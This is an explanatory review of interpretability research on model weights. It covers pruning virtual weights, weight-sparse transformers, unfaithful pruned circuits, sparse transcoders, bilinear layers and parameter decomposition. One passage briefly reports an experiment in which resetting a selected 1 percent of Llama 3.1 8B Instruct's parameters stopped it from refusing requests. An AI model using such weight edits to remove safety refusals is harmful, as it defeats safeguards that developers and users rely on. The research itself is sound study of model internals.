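An invented example shows how the basis could matter. Suppose 2,000 tokens end words, another 2,000 begin them, and the model has learned that a word-beginning token follows a word-ending one. This rule takes 4 million weights between tokens, one for each pair. Each weight helps, so no filter should remove any of them. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the same rule takes 4,001 connections, with 2,000 into the first feature, one between the features and 2,000 out of the second.

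The pruning results suggest that a better filter could bring only limited improvement. Keeping the 13.6 percent most helpful weights would preserve 99 percent of the total helpfulness, and keeping the 15 percent most effective weights preserved 98.6 percent of the model's gain over guessing. If the effects of single weights add up, as this comparison assumes, then at this level effectiveness seems to work nearly as well as helpfulness, which is harder to compute. A better filter may help more when between 1 and 15 percent of the weights are kept, since the 2.43 percent that hold 90 percent of the helpfulness would be a far shorter description.

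However, the weights' effects do not simply add up. Scaled up from the random sample to the whole model, the helpful weights together lower the loss by about 6.1 nats and the harmful ones raise it by 0.5. The net reduction of about 5.6 nats is larger than the model's actual improvement over guessing, which is 4.94 nats. Part of this gap may be sampling error, but weights that have overlapping effects or correct one another would also produce a mismatch.

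Corrections are a serious problem for any score computed by removing one weight at a time. A weight can count as helpful because it cancels interference from another, even if removing both would change nothing. For example, the position inputs to the newline feature include two sets of weights that mostly cancel. A description may therefore need fewer weights than the number scored as helpful.

A filter could take this into account by judging weights in groups. In the toy model with 128 features, Arora and colleagues trained rankings to select virtual weights, and some selections performed better than the complete set. The method needs a score for each weight, but training 331 million scores is probably feasible. They have also used it to choose 1 percent of the 8 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Resetting those parameters to their pre-fine-tuning values stopped the model from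 refusing requests and left its other abilities intact. That experiment selected ordinary parameters for a single behaviour, which is easier than describing everything a model does. Nobody has reported testing the method on the one-layer model, so the claim that no filter would do much better remains a prediction.

Finding a better basis is equally uncertain. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) offers one candidate. It splits each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into a sum of rank-one pieces. Training encourages a split in which only a few pieces are necessary on any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination, even one an adversary picks to damage the output. The pieces gave a better trade-off than transcoders between the number in use and the accuracy of the result, and they were about as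 easy to interpret.

This shows that transcoder features are not the best available units by every standard. But Braun and colleagues count the pieces needed on one input, while a description that holds for every input has to include all the connections between pieces. Those connections also pass through the residual stream, and Turner and colleagues expect them to contain similar interference.

Others doubt that a new basis is necessary. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire that the neurons of large language models are already legible. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function, often with minor related ones. He thinks much of what looked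 like superposition is one concept extended to related ones. thezvi considers the work a meaningful contribution but thinks people have overstated it.

Even if Cammarata is right, readable neurons would not make the one-layer model sparse. About 63 percent of its virtual weights, or 210 million, involve neither neurons nor features and connect tokens and positions to logits or to each other. Replacing the 4,096 features with the model's 1,024 neurons would still leave 240 million weights. The present transcoder has several polysemantic features, but a better one would not shorten the token families either. That would require replacing single tokens with groups, as in the word-endings example. Turner and colleagues mention languages and parts of speech as possible groups.

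The argument for a new basis is therefore strongest where the endpoints are easiest to interpret. Each token is easy to understand, but a list of 4,096 tokens is a poor way to state a rule about French or punctuation. In the experiment, much of the density remained after simple filtering. This doesn't establish that a sparse basis exists, since the model may be doing many small things that no set of groups would summarize well.

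### From one layer to many

Because the model has only one MLP layer, it has no connections from one feature to another. Each weight that starts at a feature ends at a logit, where its effect on the predictions is easy to calculate. In deeper models, a weight between two MLP layers has a learned feature at each end, and its effect can spread through several more layers before it reaches the output. Both the features and the estimate of effectiveness would be less reliable. Deeper models would also have connections from attention heads to later heads, which the one-layer model lacks.

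Turner and colleagues think the scores may be useful in larger models for weights that lead to the logits, but say that the scores do not scale well to frontier models for the other families. For those families, they recommend developing substitutes that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA. In the one-layer model, they found that a version of expected attribution was quite similar to effectiveness.

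Such substitutes already have some practical value. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Turner describe a test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which of several similar features would change another model's answer if suppressed. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature. The score improved to 0.381 when it was also given the features with the strongest TWERA connections from each candidate. The test covered only ten groups of three to five features, but the improvement came from connections between features, which researchers could not test in the one-layer model.

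## Models built so that their connections are easier to read

Even after pruning, it took about 50 million virtual weights to describe the one-layer language model well. Nothing in the model's training had kept the number of connections small. Other researchers have tried changing the model, the substitute model used to analyze it, or the units being connected, so that fewer connections have to be filtered out afterwards.

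### Weight-sparse transformers

The most direct way to get fewer connections is to train a model with fewer nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

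Most virtual weights in such a model are exactly zero. Suppose the residual stream has 2,000 coordinates and one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then reads about two coordinates and writes to about two. Two neurons in different layers have a nonzero virtual weight only if the first writes to a coordinate that the second reads. If neurons used coordinates at random, about one pair in 500 would meet this condition.

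The zeros also give the stream's coordinates a special role that they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would fill in the zeros. Gao and colleagues found that single coordinates often had a meaning, such as how deeply a list is nested.

One member of the team wrote in the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to ensure that interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights. That is true only if every neuron and coordinate represents one feature. On more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several neurons or coordinates that also had other functions. A weight into one of these can help with one function and interfere with another.

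To test whether the models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a mask to select a small set of nodes, called a circuit, and froze all other nodes at their average activation. A node was a neuron, a single number in a query, key or value, or a single coordinate that a component reads or writes. For the same loss on a task, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

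The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active on either kind of quote. Another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron for its keys, to find the opening quote, and the second for its values, to copy the quote's type. These two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues were therefore optimistic that one could find this circuit without choosing a task first.

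A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the previous tokens, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even without pruning. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

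That prediction is stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because it concerns inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. But Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and they chose these circuits because they looked simple. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. They thought the circuit would be hard to trace without a task to narrow the search.

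*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for a separate explanation of each weight. It finds one for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the coding model and in a sparse model trained on short stories, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

Sparsity makes models worse at predicting text. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models.

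They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary model. They trained the two together, with learned maps that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quote and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

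### Can pruning invent a circuit?

A circuit can perform a task well without being the one the model uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights on simple stories. Their circuits were again smaller than an ordinary model's on two tasks, and less clearly so on a third. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the models did before pruning.

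One check used a nonsense task that no model would have learned. In sentences where "he" or "she" belonged, the circuit had to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the nonsense task was harder, but pruning should not have found a small circuit for it.

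In the real pronoun task, one attention head of the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys for this head, so the head attended equally to every position. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining values were active almost only on names. In other circuits, some nodes changed meaning. One node was positive on men's names in the full model but negative on women's names after pruning.

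Drori also pruned a model on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should refer to the first person named. The two people always had different genders, so a circuit could use either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced circuits that were wrong on nearly every same-gender sentence.

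Some of these failures may come from changes to the method. Drori set removed activations to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits needed about 100 nodes even for pronouns. Layer normalization was another problem, because pruning shortens the stream vector and the final normalization then enlarges whatever is left. A few weak contributions can therefore produce a confident prediction. Fixing the normalization divisors at their original values made the circuits much larger. It helped one model's circuits generalize to same-gender sentences but made another model's circuits worse.

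Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. That seems right, since a sparse model has few weights whatever pruning method is used. The criticism also does not account for the failed prediction on long lists, which came from the full model. The criticism applies most to circuits supported only by their small size and low task loss.

In the comments on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suspected that the problem was more general, because with enough nodes to choose from, pruning can remove several important ones whose effects happen to cancel. The researcher suggested choosing which nodes to keep, then letting an adversary remove any combination of the others. A faithful circuit should still work after this, though the adversary needs limits so that it can't exploit random noise. Another commenter found the evidence that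 nodes change their behavior very clear, but reported that replacing removed nodes with their average values had usually given smaller circuits than replacing them with zeros, the opposite of Drori's result.

### Transcoders with few connections

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, an earlier project by Drori, leaves the language model as it is and limits the connections in its substitute. It combines cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs with sparse autoencoders for the outputs of the attention layers. Each virtual weight $V_{ts}$ from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ gets a mask $M_{ts}$, which is either 0 or 1. Leaving aside biases and a direct contribution from the token embeddings, the target's activation is

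$$z_t = \phi\Big(\sum_s M_{ts}\,V_{ts}\,z_s\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. A penalty during training pushes most masks to 0. If a target has virtual weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6 from three sources, and the masks are 0, 1 and 1, the largest weight no longer has any effect on any prompt.

This method can keep a connection through which one feature always prevents another from firing, because connections are selected during training for their usefulness. The coactivation measures ERA and TWERA cannot, because they require the two features to be active together. Olah and colleagues suggested using a learned mask of this kind to separate real weights from interference.

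A substitute with few connections could reproduce the model's activations without computing them the way the model does. Drori therefore ran the transcoders in two modes during training. In one, they read the original model's activations. In the other, each feature received only the masked contributions of earlier features. The loss penalized errors in both modes and differences between the two modes.

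Drori tested the method on Pythia-70M, which has six layers, with about 4,000 features in each dictionary. More connections per feature gave lower errors, but the improvement leveled off. Even with every connection in place, small errors in early layers corrupted the input to later ones. Many features also never became active. This problem was worse with masks, but it also occurred with ordinary training, which suggests a general fault in the setup.

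The connections often made sense. A feature for biographies, especially passages on education, received input from features for words such as "university" and "faculty". But a feature for capitalized words after "of" had 169 sources, most of which fired on "of" in different contexts. The dictionary had split "of" into many features when one would have been enough. Drori doubted that these results gave much more insight than looking up the largest virtual weights between ordinary features.

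The mask for one pair of dictionaries already has almost 17 million entries, so the method would need too much memory for large models. Drori suggested first picking about 1,000 candidate sources for each feature, based on how often each source is active together with the feature. But this would again miss inhibition.

The features also inherit the weaknesses of cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model of logical operations in which the transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of single steps while still matching the model's output. A mask can shorten such a description, but it cannot restore the missing steps.

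### MLPs without an activation function

In an ordinary MLP, one has to stop multiplying weights at each neuron's activation function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues studied layers without activation functions in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Each neuron in these layers has two read vectors, $w$ and $v$, as in a gated MLP, and its activation is the product $(w^\top x)(v^\top x)$.

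Take a neuron with $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. Its activation is $x_1 x_2$. If $x_1$ stands for "not" and $x_2$ for "good", the neuron responds when both are present, which would be useful for recognizing a negative opinion. We can write the same function with a matrix:

$$x_1x_2 = x^\top \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix} x = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

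The last expression comes from the matrix's eigenvectors, which point along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The first raises the output and the second lowers it.

| "not" | "good" | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two neurons could also compute this function, one squaring $x_1 + x_2$ and the other squaring $x_1 - x_2$. The two versions of the layer have different neurons but the same matrix. The last row of the table shows that, without biases, these layers can't distinguish an input from its negative.

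For a full layer, let $p_a$ be the write vector of neuron $a$. The output along any direction $u$ is $x^\top Q_u\, x$, with

$$Q_u = \tfrac12\sum_a (u^\top p_a)\,(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top).$$

Each coordinate of the output has one such matrix. Together, the matrices form a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with one index for the output and two for the inputs. If two earlier features write in the directions $d_j$ and $d_k$, the number $d_j^\top Q_u\, d_k$ gives the strength of their joint effect on $u$. This number is a virtual weight for a pair of features, like the virtual weights that determine attention scores, and it includes everything the layer does with the pair.

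Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors often captured most of what a matrix did in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They used the weights to construct adversarial examples, detect overfitting and find circuits in small language models. They describe bilinear layers as performing competitively with standard ones, which would mean that using them sacrifices much less performance than making weights sparse.

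But the tensor is large. For a stream of 768 dimensions, it has about 227 million distinct entries, while a layer with 3,072 neurons has about 7 million parameters. The features still share the stream's dimensions, so many of the weights on pairs of features will be interference. Multiplying two stray inputs of 0.2 gives only 0.04, but multiplying a stray input of 0.2 by a real one of 5 gives 1, and the layer has no threshold to remove it. The description also becomes more complex with depth, because two bilinear layers in a row give products of up to four inputs, and twelve give products of up to 4,096. The exact description is therefore practical for one layer at a time. Attention and normalization also remain nonlinear.

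### Looking for new units in the weights

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained model unchanged and looks for better units than heads and neurons. Its proponents argue that heads and neurons are divisions in the architecture, and that training doesn't necessarily give each one a separate function. If three heads share a task, a virtual weight matrix between two of them describes only part of the connection, and if one neuron takes part in several tasks, its virtual weights mix those tasks together.

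In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues also object to transcoders. They argue that a transcoder computes a different kind of function from the layer it replaces, so its features are hard to translate back into parameters. That makes it difficult to edit the model's weights predictably or to know how the model will behave on unfamiliar text.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It splits all of a model's parameters into components that add up to the original. It aims to make each component as simple as possible and to need as few of them as possible on any input. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called this method impractical because it required too much computation and was sensitive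 to its settings. Their new method uses smaller components and removes them at random to find out which ones matter.

The 2026 version, which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a 67-million-parameter language model, writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where each piece reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can represent mechanisms in superposition. A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. During training, the method weakens the unnecessary pieces, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that does the most damage, and penalizes any change in the model's output.

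The choice of which combinations to remove matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that removes all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once could drop the pair from its explanation. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 5, so both are necessary under the adversarial test. *\[Linkpost\] Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that this test also seemed important for finding the right pieces in circuits. The commenter proposed the same remedy for Drori's pruned circuits.

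The model's 24 weight matrices, excluding embeddings, split into about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 are needed at each token. Pieces of the attention layers typically span several heads. In one layer, a query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" works with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues edited pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

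The accuracy depends on what one removes.

| Pieces kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only the necessary pieces | 2.94 to 3.02 |

The last row corresponds to the original model after only 8 to 12 percent of its training. The resistance to adversaries is also limited. The predictions differed from the original by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and by 25 nats after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance would not necessarily be desirable, but the 25-nat difference makes it unclear how much the supposedly unnecessary pieces contribute.

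Whether the pieces offer a better trade-off than transcoders also depends on the training objective. Parameter decomposition trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the output of single layers. When the researchers matched the objectives, the overall advantage disappeared, though the pieces still held up better than transcoders when the test differed from the training.

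The search for pieces has other difficulties. Some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty for pieces that are necessary too often. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes another variant, reports that the method's sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong. A commenter on the method's announcement wrote that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token.

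The new units still communicate through the same bottleneck between layers. If an earlier piece writes along $u_c$ and a later one reads along $v_{c'}$, their virtual weight is $v_{c'}^\top u_c$, up to normalization. Turner and colleagues therefore expect interference between the pieces too. They did not test this, but the model has thousands of pieces and a stream of only 768 dimensions, so most pairs almost certainly overlap to some degree. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect superposition to cause more interactions between pieces than matter for the output.

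### What each method gives up

Weight-sparse training comes closest to producing a model whose weights a person could read in full, because the unwanted connections are absent from the model. The resulting models are too inefficient to replace the ones people use, and nobody knows how closely their circuits resemble those in ordinary models. Bilinear layers reduce performance much less, but developers have to choose them before training, and their weights are easy to read only within a layer.

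The other two methods apply to models that already exist. Sparse transcoders provide a fixed set of connections, but these belong to a less accurate substitute for the model, and attention remains unexplained. Parameter decomposition describes the model's own weights, including attention, but doesn't provide a fixed set because the necessary pieces change with every token. The measured drawbacks are hard to compare because each project used different models and data. The choice is between a short list of connections in an approximation of the model and a more faithful list of parts whose connections still need filtering.
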